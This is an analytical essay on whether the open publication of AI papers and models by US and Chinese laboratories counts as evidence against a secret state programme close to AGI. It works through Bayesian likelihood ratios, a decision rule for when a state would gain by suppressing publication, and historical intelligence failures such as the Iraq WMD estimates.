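# Would a State Close to AGI Stop Rivals from Publishing? What Open AI Research Can Show about Secret Programmes

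## The argument from open publication, step by step

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The United States and China both treat AI as a strategic technology, and observers of their rivalry sometimes ask whether either government runs a secret programme, meaning a state-directed AI effort whose existence or progress it hides from the public and from other states. One way for outsiders to investigate is to look at what AI laboratories publish. The simplest argument is that the state could have stopped these papers and models from being released but did not, so it has no secret programme close to AGI.

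Such indirect evidence is appealing because direct evidence is scarce and some of the claims come from interested parties. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. Secret work is also hard to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates systems used only internally as harder to monitor than publicly available ones, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still lists the detection of secret AI projects among its open questions. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) finds AI harder to spot than earlier covert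 weapons programmes, because only data centres and chips leave much of a physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. By contrast, anyone can read and count papers and model releases.

### What a paper, a set of weights and an API give away

A method paper explains how to build or train a system, which makes it more useful to others than a paper that reports only test scores. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, has published some good examples of method papers. As a guest explained in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, its engineers worked in assembly language, a layer below Nvidia's usual programming platform, CUDA, to get more performance from their chips. DeepSeek also published a reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Wang, the guest in Rest of World's *Can open-source beat OpenAI?*, said that it is becoming the default at many US laboratories.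 Readers of such a paper still need chips, data and engineers, but they don't have to search for an idea that works. That search can take considerable effort because, according to Scher, practitioners report that many ideas which do well in small experiments scale poorly.

A model's weights are its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are open if the developer lets anyone download them. A rival with the hardware can then run the model, alter it and build on it without asking permission. For the most capable models that hardware can cost millions of dollars, as Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The rival usually does not get the training code or the datasets, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prefers "open-weight"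 to the looser "open source". The developer cannot take a release back once copies are online. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives this as the reason decisions before release matter so much.

An API (application programming interface) lets customers send requests to a model over a network while the weights stay on the developer's machines. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) explains that the developer can watch what customers do, cut them off, or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the general idea to Shevlane, who calls it "structured access". A rival who buys access learns what the model can do and may train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The rival does not see the weights or the training method.

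A government that wanted to protect a lead could therefore allow an API release but block the laboratory's paper on how it trained the model. We can infer little from a state allowing a release unless we know what the release contained.

### Rivals at home and rivals abroad

The word "rival" is ambiguous in a way that changes the argument. In the home case, a state with a secret programme stops laboratories under its own jurisdiction from publishing. Suppose that Beijing had such a programme and ordered DeepSeek to stop describing its training methods because American laboratories read its papers. The Chinese state's rivals would be those American readers rather than DeepSeek.

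Now suppose that Washington had the programme and wanted Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, to stop releasing weights. In this foreign case, the state has no authority over the laboratories it is trying to silence. The United States has used chips as its chokepoint on Chinese AI, as Transformer recounts, but a shortage of chips limits what a laboratory can train without stopping it from publishing the results. In ChinaTalk's fictional scenario *China's Mythos Moment*, the US government forbids its contractors to build with a strong Chinese open model but does not outlaw the model, because it would look silly to ban a file that anyone can torrent.

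If a government's own laboratories publish, it has chosen to allow this, or at least passed up the chance to stop it, but it may have no say over what foreign laboratories publish.

### The four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. Recognition: the state can tell which results would help a rival.
2. Motive: stopping those results gains the state more than it costs.
3. Power: the state can stop them.
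4. Visibility: outsiders would notice if it did.

Conclusion: useful open results count against a secret programme close to AGI.

A censor may struggle to recognise an important result, because its value may show only at a larger scale than its authors reached. Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues in which several of the most consequential algorithmic advances brought different benefits in small and large training runs. He also cites an estimate that around half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia) to develop, so a censor who watched only the big laboratories could miss a lot. Finished models raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's Mythos found longstanding vulnerabilities in widely used software, and the company at first limited access to organisations it trusted. In ChinaTalk's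 *Kimi and Xi*, staff writers discussed what a Chinese model of that class would mean, and whether Beijing had any mechanism to catch one before its weights were openly released.

The boldest prediction on Motive comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he expects the US government to rank AGI secrets among its most important defence secrets within a few years and to move a core team of a few hundred researchers to a secure location. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a forum post that quotes him at length, replies that electricity, steel and computing also became essential to armies, yet governments left the early steps of production open and guarded only the last few. If AI follows the same pattern, a state could let the base technology circulate and hide only what it builds on top, and Motive would fail even though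 the secret programme existed. A commenter on the post objects that building the enormous computing cluster is a hard step that a state can guard, much as uranium enrichment was for the bomb, and that electricity had no such step. The objection is fair, but it gives a state more reason to guard chips and weights than to censor papers. The case for censoring papers depends on the commenter's further point, taken from Aschenbrenner, that better algorithms reduce the size of the cluster required and so become secrets too.

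China's government, at least, clearly has the power to stop publication at home. Webster has no doubt that it can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, through law or by other means. States mostly lack the power to stop publication abroad.

The argument requires outsiders to see the suppression, but not the programme itself. This makes it attractive, since an outsider who cannot see into a secret laboratory may still see that papers have stopped. But companies also withhold work for their own business or safety reasons, so an outsider can mistake ordinary silence for suppression. In 2026 Alibaba kept the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series behind an API, and some observers wondered whether the government was behind the decision. Webster thinks business reasons are the most likely explanation, and with Qwen 3.8 the company went back to releasing the weights of its top models.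 An outsider can just as easily miss real suppression. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* offers a guess that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is announced. If that is roughly right, an official order to wait four months would look like an ordinary delay.

Specialists might notice missing papers long before other outsiders did. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* records that when DeepSeek startled financial markets in early 2025, keen analysts had been following it for some time and scientists knew some of its methods, but participants in the broader American discussion were surprised.

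Because none of the premises is certain, open results can't rule out a secret programme near AGI, but they do lower the odds of one. How far they lower them depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely such results are without such a programme than with one. The argument doesn't apply to programmes far from AGI. A state that has only begun has little to protect and plenty to learn from the open literature, including its own laboratories' papers, so it would let publication continue.

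What counts as "close" depends on the definition of AGI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, defines AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a definition repeated in its paper *Two Loops* (2026). *Two Loops* interprets China's term "general AI" as systems with broad abilities that serve development goals such as manufacturing productivity. A Chinese programme to build such systems could be large, well funded and partly secret without being close to AGI in the Commission's sense, and the argument would then not apply to it.

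### Who reasons this way

No single author appears to have made the whole argument. Aschenbrenner makes the first half, that a state near AGI will lock down its secrets, but in the passages quoted in the forum post he does not conclude from open publication that there is no programme.

Webster does reason backwards from the open releases, though to a different and weaker conclusion. Observers had speculated since January 2025, when DeepSeek released a capable open-weight reasoning model, that Beijing would force Chinese developers to stop releasing models openly, but the open releases continued. Webster argues in August 2026 that the government could have stopped them, so its officials did not see the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, three leading Chinese models, as "an unacceptable risk". He had made the same point a month earlier in his newsletter piece *Is China about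 to constrain open AI models?* (2026), arguing that the absence of limits suggests officials do not worry enough about the security risks to block releases.

That is a conclusion about what officials thought of certain models. It implies that there is no secret programme only if a state with such a programme would have judged the same models differently, which Webster does not claim and which could easily be false. People running a programme far ahead of Kimi K3 might find nothing in Kimi K3 worth hiding, and the officials who deal with the companies might not know that the programme exists. Webster's examples are also all weights. He repeats a Silicon Valley estimate that the leading open Chinese models trail the American ones by roughly six months. On that estimate, their weights give American laboratories little that they lack, but a new training method might give them more.

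Webster imagines officials weighing the dangers of dissent at home, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons, but not the loss of a hidden lead. One of his explanations for Beijing's calm is also a poor basis for the stronger argument. He suggests that officials may feel they can wait because a follower can watch the Americans run into trouble first. A government with its own programme close to AGI would have much less reason to think of itself as a follower, so anyone who uses this explanation to argue that there is no such programme is assuming the conclusion.

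The inference from open weights hardly applies to the United States. Leading American developers do not release their best models openly, so, as Webster notes in a footnote to *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, nobody can observe whether Washington would intervene if they did.

Webster also distrusts the question of why Beijing has not barred open releases, because it assumes there was reason to expect a ban. That expectation comes from somebody's theory of how Chinese leaders see threats, and he says he is far from immune to such theories himself. He is reminded of the American scholars who kept asking why China had not democratised as it grew richer, a question one of his professors compared to waiting for Godot. His doubt weakens the argument about secret programmes more than it weakens his own inference. If Beijing was never going to suppress AI research, with or without a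 secret programme, then the lack of suppression is no evidence either way about whether such a programme exists.

On LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, people look for missing researchers as a sign of a secret project. One reply in the thread *What would be the signs of AI Manhattan projects starting* suggests that prominent experts would suddenly lower their profile or disappear as they went into clandestine work. Another post, *What was the official story for many top physicists*, says most people its author knows agree that if AGI needs top researchers, nobody could build it in secret, because the world would notice them leaving their jobs and gathering at a military facility. This reasoning leads to a relative of the argument from open publication, that no state has recruited the well-known researchers because they still publish. This version needs neither a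 censor nor Motive and Power, since the researchers would stop publishing simply because they had gone to work somewhere else.

The forum writers themselves recognise weaknesses in the argument. The author who reports the consensus then asks how the US government managed it with physicists during the war. In the other thread, one reply warns that a government would notice anyone tracking experts too openly and would change its behaviour. Another suggests hiding the project inside a public one, such as a moon base, that would plausibly need the same people. Scher puts the number of people who matter to frontier AI development in the thousands or tens of thousands, which is few enough to watch. But if AI systems come to do most of the research, as *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* supposes, far fewer people would need to know about a project, and few would have to vanish.

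Other writers have concluded that China is not racing towards AGI, but they rely on different evidence and should not be counted as supporters of this argument. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, relies on evidence about funding, computing clusters and policy documents. Transformer stresses that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, in The Wire China, see no signs of major investment in a Manhattan-type project, and they explain Beijing's support for open source by the goodwill and worldwide base of developers it brings.

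Others read Chinese intentions differently. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, describes AGI as a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning. Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told a Washington think tank in May 2025 that he assumes China's "best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume the same (The Washington Times, 2025). Under that assumption, no open paper or model could count as evidence against a secret programme, however useful it was to a rival.

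## How much an open paper or a silence can show

Michael Kuiken advises assuming that China hides its best AI work. His advice conflicts with the argument from open publication over how likely a state with a secret programme near AGI would be to still allow useful results to be published. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, provides a way to calculate how much this disagreement matters.

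### When missing evidence counts

The rule is easiest to follow in odds. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19: one chance that the programme exists against nineteen that it doesn't. After an observation, the new odds are

old odds × (probability of the observation with a programme ÷ probability of it without one).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Its numerator is the probability of the evidence if a programme exists, so evidence against a programme gives a ratio below 1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

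*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) applies this formula to missing evidence. One of its examples is Bertrand Russell's china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. Nobody would have seen the teapot even if it were there, so the ratio is 1 and the lack of sightings is worthless as evidence. The paper contrasts this with a person who says nothing when a partner accuses them of an affair. Someone who is at all reluctant to lie is more likely to deny a false accusation than a true one, so the silence is a reason to believe the accusation.

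If a secret programme makes suppression more likely, then seeing no suppression must make the programme less likely, even if only slightly. Brewer, who writes on the philosophy of geology, discusses Elliott Sober's probabilistic treatment of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", on which the slogan is false if taken literally. It is still a fair warning in the many cases where the evidence was unlikely to turn up anyway, because the drop in probability is then too small to matter.

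How much an absence matters therefore depends on how well the observer's sources cover the subject. *The Epistemology of Absence-Based Inference* presents the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's term for this, "epistemic coverage", which means roughly that the source would have reported the fact if it were true. Someone who reads a newspaper every day can safely conclude from its silence that no earthquake destroyed the capital yesterday, but can't rule out that a minister met a spy. Outsiders who watch AI research have good coverage of whether a leading laboratory has stopped publishing altogether, but poor coverage of whether a single paper is missing.

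Brewer also defends treating an absence as evidence when coverage is poor. Some geologists infer from the lack of certain rocks in very old strata that plate tectonics had not yet begun, although the rocks may not have survived. Brewer thinks the inference is worth making because making it leads researchers to examine its assumptions. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio.

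### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, including the 5% prior for a secret programme close to AGI.

| What outsiders see | Probability with a programme | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open results | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.7% |
| Open results, if a programme would tolerate them | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 4.5% |
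| Silence | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 27% |
| Silence, if companies often withhold anyway | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.17 | 6% |

In the top row, odds of 1 to 19 multiplied by one third become 1 to 57, a probability of about 1.7%. The second row changes only the guess about how a state with a programme would behave, and the papers then barely change the odds. Two observers can read the same journals, agree on every technical detail and still reach different conclusions, because one expects a secretive state to restrict publishing and the other doesn't. Evidence about how states with secret leads have behaved might settle that disagreement, but reading more AI papers won't.

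In this example, silence changes the estimate more than openness does, because openness was the more likely observation from the start.

Commercial withholding removes most of silence's value as evidence of a programme. The last row slightly understates what remains, because it keeps the probability of silence at 0.7 with a programme even though companies now withhold more often there too. If a state with a programme blocks two thirds of what its companies would have released, the probability of silence is about 0.87 with a programme and 0.6 without one, and silence raises the probability of a programme from 5% to 7%. Either way, an outsider who sees a company go quiet learns very little about the state.

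It also matters who is silent. Young and colleagues showed 325 British participants eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of a tax reform. Participants drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister, who would know the answer, than when he was a junior member with no connection to the subject. They also drew stronger conclusions when the question came in Parliament, where lying was illegal, than when it came from a journalist in the street. Their average answers fitted the Bayesian model closely. The experiment shows how people reason from silence when they know the speaker's motives and knowledge. Outsiders seldom know these things about a laboratory, and one that publishes no new training method may have none to publish.

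The example also assumes the home case, in which the state can stop the laboratories concerned. In the foreign case, the two probabilities are nearly equal whatever the state wants. If a secret American programme could lower the chance of a useful Chinese paper only from 0.9 to 0.88, the paper's appearance would reduce the probability that the programme exists from 5% to 4.9%.

### Ten papers under one policy

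The ratios for several papers can be multiplied only if officials decided on each paper independently, and governments tend to set a policy and apply it. If outsiders count ten useful papers from laboratories under one government, multiplying ten ratios of one third would give about 1 in 59,000 and reduce the 5% to less than one in a million, which is not a credible result.

The 0.3 in the table could easily come from such a policy. Suppose a state with a programme has a one-in-three chance of leaving its laboratories alone, and otherwise blocks everything useful. If it leaves them alone, each paper appears with the usual probability of 0.9, so the overall probability is 0.3. Once one paper is out, the observer knows that the state isn't blocking, and further papers are just as likely with a programme as without one. The probability of a programme is therefore 1.7% whether one paper appears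 or a thousand.

Intelligence agencies have made this mistake with their own reports. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 war found that a steady run of short items in the President's Daily Brief seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source.

Later papers add evidence when officials had a reason to reconsider allowing publication, for example because a foreign laboratory had just copied a method or because the supposed programme had moved much closer to AGI. Old papers also lose relevance, so a result that a government allowed to be published in 2024 is weak evidence about a programme that may have neared AGI only in 2026.

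A paper's content matters much more than how many other papers came out with it. Suppose that a state with a secret programme would allow a routine report of test scores with probability 0.85, and a state without one with probability 0.9. Seeing the report lowers the probability of a programme from 5% to 4.7%, and further reports of the same kind under the same policy lower it no further. A paper describing a method that lets any rival train an equally good model for half the cost is stronger evidence. A company might keep such a method to itself even without a state programme, so suppose the probability of publication is 0.6 without a programme and 0.1 with one. If the paper appears, the probability of a programme falls from 5% to 0.9%. An observer looking for a hidden programme should therefore concentrate on the few papers that the state would have most wanted to stop.

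### Cover, selective suppression and distant programmes

A state that knows outsiders watch its journals can let papers through as cover. This raises the probability of open publication, given a secret programme, from 0.3 towards 0.9, and at 0.9 the observer learns nothing from seeing open papers. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, written for intelligence analysts, warns against dismissing deception merely because there is no sign of it. Heuer is right that the hypothesis should stay on the list, since a competent deceiver leaves few signs, but keeping it there doesn't make it more probable.

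Open papers could be a decoy, but they count as evidence for a secret programme only if a state with a programme would publish more than a state without one. Even then, if openness is 90% likely without a programme, it can be at most 100% likely with one, so open papers can raise the probability of a programme from 5% to at most about 5.5%. Anyone who believes much more strongly than that in a hidden programme must be relying on something other than the open papers.

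Allowing papers to be published as cover can also help rivals, and how much it helps them depends on the paper. A state can allow benchmark reports and papers on minor applications with almost no loss to its secret programme. If it allowed a paper on a method that would bring a rival months closer to AGI, it would give away part of the lead that it is trying to protect. So the possibility of cover removes most of the evidential value of routine papers but leaves much of the value of decisive ones.

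Selective suppression is harder to detect. A censor with good technical advice could stop only the two or three results that mattered. Ordinary papers would then appear at the same rate with or without a programme, so the only evidence would be whether the decisive results were published. On the figures used for the method paper, learning that a laboratory has found such a method and hasn't published it raises the probability of a secret programme from 5% to about 11%.

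Outsiders rarely know that, however. If there was only a one in five chance that anyone had found the method by then, its absence raises the probability of a secret programme from 5% to just 5.5%, because the most likely explanation is that there was nothing to suppress. Under selective suppression, a decisive open result is therefore strong evidence against a programme, while a missing one is very weak evidence for it unless someone can show that the result existed. Outsiders, like censors, may also fail to recognise a decisive paper when it appears.

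A state may also have a secret programme that is nowhere near AGI. This possibility needs its own probability, say 25%, alongside 5% for a programme close to AGI and 70% for no programme at all. A state with a distant programme has little to protect, so the probability of open results is 0.9, the same as with no programme. After the open results, the probability of a programme close to AGI falls from 5% to 1.7%, as before. The probability of a distant programme rises from 25% to about 26%, because a close one has become less likely. The probability of a secret programme of either kind falls from 30% to about 28%. Reading the 1.7% as the chance that a government has any secret AI effort would therefore understate that chance by a factor of about sixteen.

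### Assuming that the best is hidden

Kuiken made his remark on 19 May 2025 at a Center for a New American Security event. He has since become vice chair of his commission, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, according to its hearing transcript *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026). The Washington Times reported him as saying that China was doing better than Americans think and that Americans should learn from DeepSeek's sudden gains earlier that year. In a separate interview with the newspaper that month, he offered an explanation: export controls force Chinese engineers to look for solutions that American laboratories, which work under fewer constraints, may never need.

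These are good reasons to think that Americans underestimate Chinese laboratories, but they are weak evidence that China hides its best work, because the people DeepSeek surprised had not read research that was already openly published.

Kuiken is almost certainly right in a weak sense. Models are usually released after a delay, so the best Chinese model at any moment is probably one that the public can't use. The same is true of the best American model, and neither case requires a secret state programme. His advice bears on the argument from open publication only in the stronger sense that the Chinese state is holding back something well ahead of what its companies release.

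An observer who assumes this "at all times" will take open papers as cover for a secret programme and missing papers as a sign of one, though Kuiken didn't state either inference.

The worked example shows why nobody can count both openness and silence as signs of a programme. With a 5% prior, the chance of seeing open results is 87% and the chance of silence is 13%. Openness would lower the estimate to 1.7% and silence would raise it to 27%, and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is 5%. The weighted average equals the prior whatever the figures, so if one outcome would raise the estimate, the other must lower it. A person who expects to be more convinced tomorrow whatever happens should already be more convinced today, and needs to give the reason. It is consistent to say that neither outcome would change the estimate, but then the publication record is irrelevant to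 the argument.

Unlike the blanket assumption, a more careful version can be tested. Someone might predict that a state with a programme will release many minor papers but stop publishing its best work on training methods. If important training methods kept appearing, that would count against the prediction.

In 1976 the American government asked Team B, a panel of outside experts chosen for their dark view of Soviet intentions, to review its official intelligence estimates. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to detect American missile submarines by means other than sound. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) called the absence of a deployed system hard to understand given that investment, and suggested that the Soviets might in fact have deployed one. The investment was a fair reason to start with a higher probability that a system existed, but the failure to see one was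 no reason to raise it further, since analysts are at least as likely to see no system when there is none as when there is one. Team B had a stronger case when it objected that the official estimate treated the chance of Soviet success as zero, and when it asked for a review by scientists with no stake in the answer.

American analysts first underestimated Iraq's nuclear weapons programme and later overestimated it. In November 1990 they had detected no coordinated programme and concluded that Iraq would probably not have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they found that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected. According to the WMD Commission, that shock shaped their estimates for years. By 2002 most agencies believed that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes matched the size and material of those in rockets that Iraq had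 declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts treated the rocket explanation as a cover story. The commission called the result a theory that "almost could not be disproved". After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq's enrichment work had essentially ended in 1991.

The commission considered the analysts' suspicion reasonable, because Iraq had deceived inspectors before. It blamed them for turning that suspicion into a presumption and then demanding proof that the weapons did not exist. In 1990 they had relied too heavily on the absence of evidence, but by 2002 they would accept hardly anything as evidence against the programme's existence.

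China's openness has another explanation that doesn't require deception. Kuiken's own commission, the USCC, argued in 2026 that open models support China's industrial strategy, because their wide use in factories, robotics and research may produce specialised data that American companies can't easily obtain. If the USCC is right, Beijing has a reason to allow open models whether or not it also runs a secret programme. That makes open publication weaker evidence against such a programme, because Beijing would be more likely to allow it even while running one. It equally weakens the suspicion that the open models are a screen.

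Kuiken's advice is easier to defend as a rule for planning. People insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, exceeds its cost. If that loss is a hundred times the cost, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 1%, so a government could sensibly adopt it at 1.7% while believing that there is almost certainly no secret programme.

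Whether a precaution is worthwhile also depends on its cost, and the one Kuiken prefers is expensive. His commission had urged Congress to set up a project like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, a proposal he discussed in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). At the May event he put the price at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. Suppose, for illustration, that the project's only benefit were to prevent a loss of $1 trillion if China had a hidden programme. The project would then be worth its cost if the probability of such a programme were above 1% at his lower figure, or above 3% at his higher one. At 1.7%, the answer would depend on which figure was right.

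That calculation leaves out the possibility that a crash programme would provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to guard against. Kuiken dismisses this worry, arguing that an AI arms race is already under way, but a race between companies can get worse if governments join it. Tighter security at American laboratories is easier to justify, because it would also protect them from ordinary spying. In April 2025 the company Gladstone AI reported, based on interviews with researchers, executives and intelligence officers, that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories.

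## When a leading state would gain by stopping publication

In the worked example, the figure of 0.3 for open results was based on a guess that a state with a secret programme close to AGI would usually stop useful papers. That guess depends on the premises of Motive and Recognition. A state has a good reason to let its laboratories publish if it would lose more than it gained by stopping them, and a state that can't tell a useful result from a harmless one will stop the wrong papers.

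### A rule for the home case

Whether a state with a secret programme gains by silencing its own laboratories depends on four quantities:

- r, the months a rival gains from the open results;
- d, the months the state's own effort loses when its laboratories stop sharing;
- q, the chance that the silence gives the programme away;
- x, the months by which an alerted rival speeds up.

Suppression denies the rival r months. It costs the state d months for certain and x months with probability q, so it pays only if

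r > d + qx.

If r = 2, d = 1 and x = 6, suppression saves the state 2 months. When the chance of exposure is 0.3, it also loses the state an expected 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8 months, so the state does better to let the papers appear. When the chance is 0.1, the expected loss is 1.6 months and suppression is the better choice. The break-even point is a chance of one in six. These figures are invented, like those in the worked example, but changing them one at a time shows what the decision depends on.

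| Situation | r | d | q | x | Cost (d + qx) | Does suppression pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ban, easily noticed | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 6 | 2.8 | No |
| General ban, rarely noticed | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 6 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Easily noticed, but the rival is already near full speed | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Rarely noticed, but home laboratories depend heavily on each other | 2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 3.1 | No |
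| Ban on one decisive method | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.5 | Yes |

Given the third row, Kuiken's advice to assume that China's best work is hidden could leave Beijing with less to lose from suppressing papers. If Americans already act on that assumption, silence from Chinese laboratories would alarm them less.

The last row matters most for the argument from open publication. A state can gain by suppressing a few decisive papers even when it would not gain from a general ban, so Motive is much better supported for those papers than for AI research in general.

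### What makes the four quantities large or small

Laboratories that can't read one another's work repeat it. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* studied an American law that, by default, made patent applications public 18 months after filing, and found that the law reduced duplicated research in both the American and European patent systems.

The philosopher Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, offers a model of the same effect, which he calls too simple to be realistic. In the model, building advanced AI takes several key ideas, and researchers find each one at a steady rate. If there are four ideas, and a laboratory working alone has a 50% chance of finding each within a year, its chance of finding all four in that year is about 6%. Two such laboratories that share everything have a 75% chance of finding each idea and about a 32%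 chance of finding all four.

A state could circulate papers privately among cleared staff at several laboratories. This would reduce d, but every additional reader could leak them, so q would rise. A closed network also loses some benefits of publishing. According to *The field factor*, firms publish partly to attract scientists and to build the skill they need to absorb outside research. Bostrom points out that researchers like to build reputations, and that openness lets managers compare their own work with outside standards.

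The rival's gain, r, depends on its hardware. Bostrom argues that if every developer has the same algorithms, most of the remaining differences come from computing power and data. A rival with plenty of chips can therefore gain more from a published method than a rival with few. On this point, open papers would be a greater threat to a Chinese programme than to an American one, because American rivals have more chips, except where a paper explains how to manage with fewer.

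The chance of exposure depends on how much outsiders expect laboratories to publish. Where companies already withhold most of their methods, a state can stop the remaining publication with little risk, because observers will attribute the silence to commercial secrecy. There is also less left to suppress, so r is smaller too. Where laboratories usually publish, a sudden stop is conspicuous, and Bostrom remarks that trying to keep something secret sometimes only draws attention to it. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that there was an American bomb project from the absence of published fission papers. q should count only the risk that the silence adds, excluding cases where spies would have found the programme anyway.

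Timing affects all four. Bostrom observes that if advanced AI is still far off, anything published now will probably have spread widely before the final stage, so a project could start open and close later. A state then loses little by allowing early papers. But outsiders are most likely to notice a project closing late, after they have watched it publish for years. A patient government might prefer its companies to publish less gradually, for reasons that look commercial.

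### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats all months as equally valuable, but they may not be. Bostrom imagines a developer who needs six more months to make a finished system controllable. If it has a seven-month lead and open papers shorten that lead by two months, it can no longer finish the work without falling behind. Losing two months would matter much less to a developer with a three-year lead. A state with a narrow lead might accept a suppression policy that looks unfavourable on average, because it fears losing its lead just before the work is finished.

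An alerted rival could also sabotage the leader's programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a scenario in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects, or hold them back by threatening to. Sabotage could harm the programme more than any acceleration by the rival, but x doesn't include it, or the danger that a frightened rival takes more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that a laggard which is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard may use it while still behind. A leader that cares about accidents abroad therefore has more to lose from exposure than the rule accounts for.

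Exposure becomes more likely the longer a ban lasts. If outsiders have a 5% chance each month of working out why publication stopped, the chance is about 26% after six months and 46% after a year. A longer ban also keeps more papers from the rival, but a rival that learns of the programme only a month before it succeeds has little time to respond. On balance, this favours a short ban near the end over a long one that starts early.

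The rule also assumes that a government weighs gains and losses for the country as a whole. But an official can be blamed for letting a damaging paper through, while nobody can identify a discovery that a ban prevented, so officials may suppress more than the rule recommends. Ministries that promote industry have the opposite bias, because companies that can't publish lose customers and staff.

### Officials who don't know what to stop

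The argument so far assumes that the censor knows which papers matter. In a secret programme, the people who know this are inside it, and security rules normally restrict what they can tell outsiders. Officials who review papers or approve model releases may never have heard of the programme, or may not be cleared to know which problem it has just solved or which one is holding it up. An outsider's paper on the problem holding it up could greatly help a rival, yet look to the reviewer like a minor technical improvement.

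A policy that would otherwise help the state can hurt it if the censor is poorly informed. In the second row of the table, a complete ban saved the state 2 months and lost it 1.6. Suppose instead that reviewers stop half the papers more or less at random. This saves one month and slows the state's own laboratories by half a month. If outsiders are just as likely to notice, exposure still loses the state 0.6 months on average, so it loses 1.1 months in total and is slightly worse off than if it had done nothing.

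The programme could give reviewers a list of topics to stop. Reviewers would then recognise the important papers, but anyone who saw the list would learn what the programme considers important. Suppose the list lets reviewers stop publication of the one decisive method, so that the programme gains 1.5 months and loses 0.2. A rival that obtains the list learns both that the programme exists and where to look, so it might speed up by ten months rather than six. The list is worth having only if the chance of a leak is below 13%. Officials could disguise the important topics by adding irrelevant ones, but reviewers would then stop harmless papers too, and d would rise.

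The programme could instead lend its own scientists to the reviewers. They would recognise more of the sensitive papers, but they would lose time that the programme presumably wants for research. An author whose paper is refused would also learn that somebody in government cares about its subject. If three groups had papers on the same technique refused and compared notes, they would be able to work out part of the list of restricted subjects.

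Sometimes nobody in the country recognises what a result is worth. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how radio waves scatter, and American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft.

The publication of a decisive method is the best evidence against a programme, but it is weaker if reviewers often fail to recognise such papers. In the earlier example, publication cut the probability of a programme from 5% to 0.9%. If reviewers would miss half of these papers, the chance of publication under a programme rises from 0.1 to at least 0.3, and the probability of a programme falls only to about 2.6%. Outsiders can partly allow for this by giving more weight to results whose importance was obvious when they appeared.

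### Why a leader may want foreign rivals to keep publishing

A state with a secret programme would read the foreign papers that it might want to stop. If Washington had such a programme, Chinese method papers would give it free research and help it judge how far behind the Chinese laboratories were. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how the United States could measure its lead if it ran a national project, and a rival's publications are one of the few sources available without spying. If the rival stopped publishing, the leader would lose its best means of noticing a secret programme there.

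A second version of the rule takes this into account. Let g be the months that the leader gains by reading the rival's papers, h the months that the rival's own laboratories gain by reading one another's, and t the months that third states gain, reduced to reflect how much less the leader fears them. Let s be the chance that pressure on the foreign laboratories works. The leader benefits from trying only if

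s(h + t − g) > qx.

Here q is the chance that the attempt, rather than the silence, exposes the programme. The leader runs that risk whether or not the attempt succeeds.

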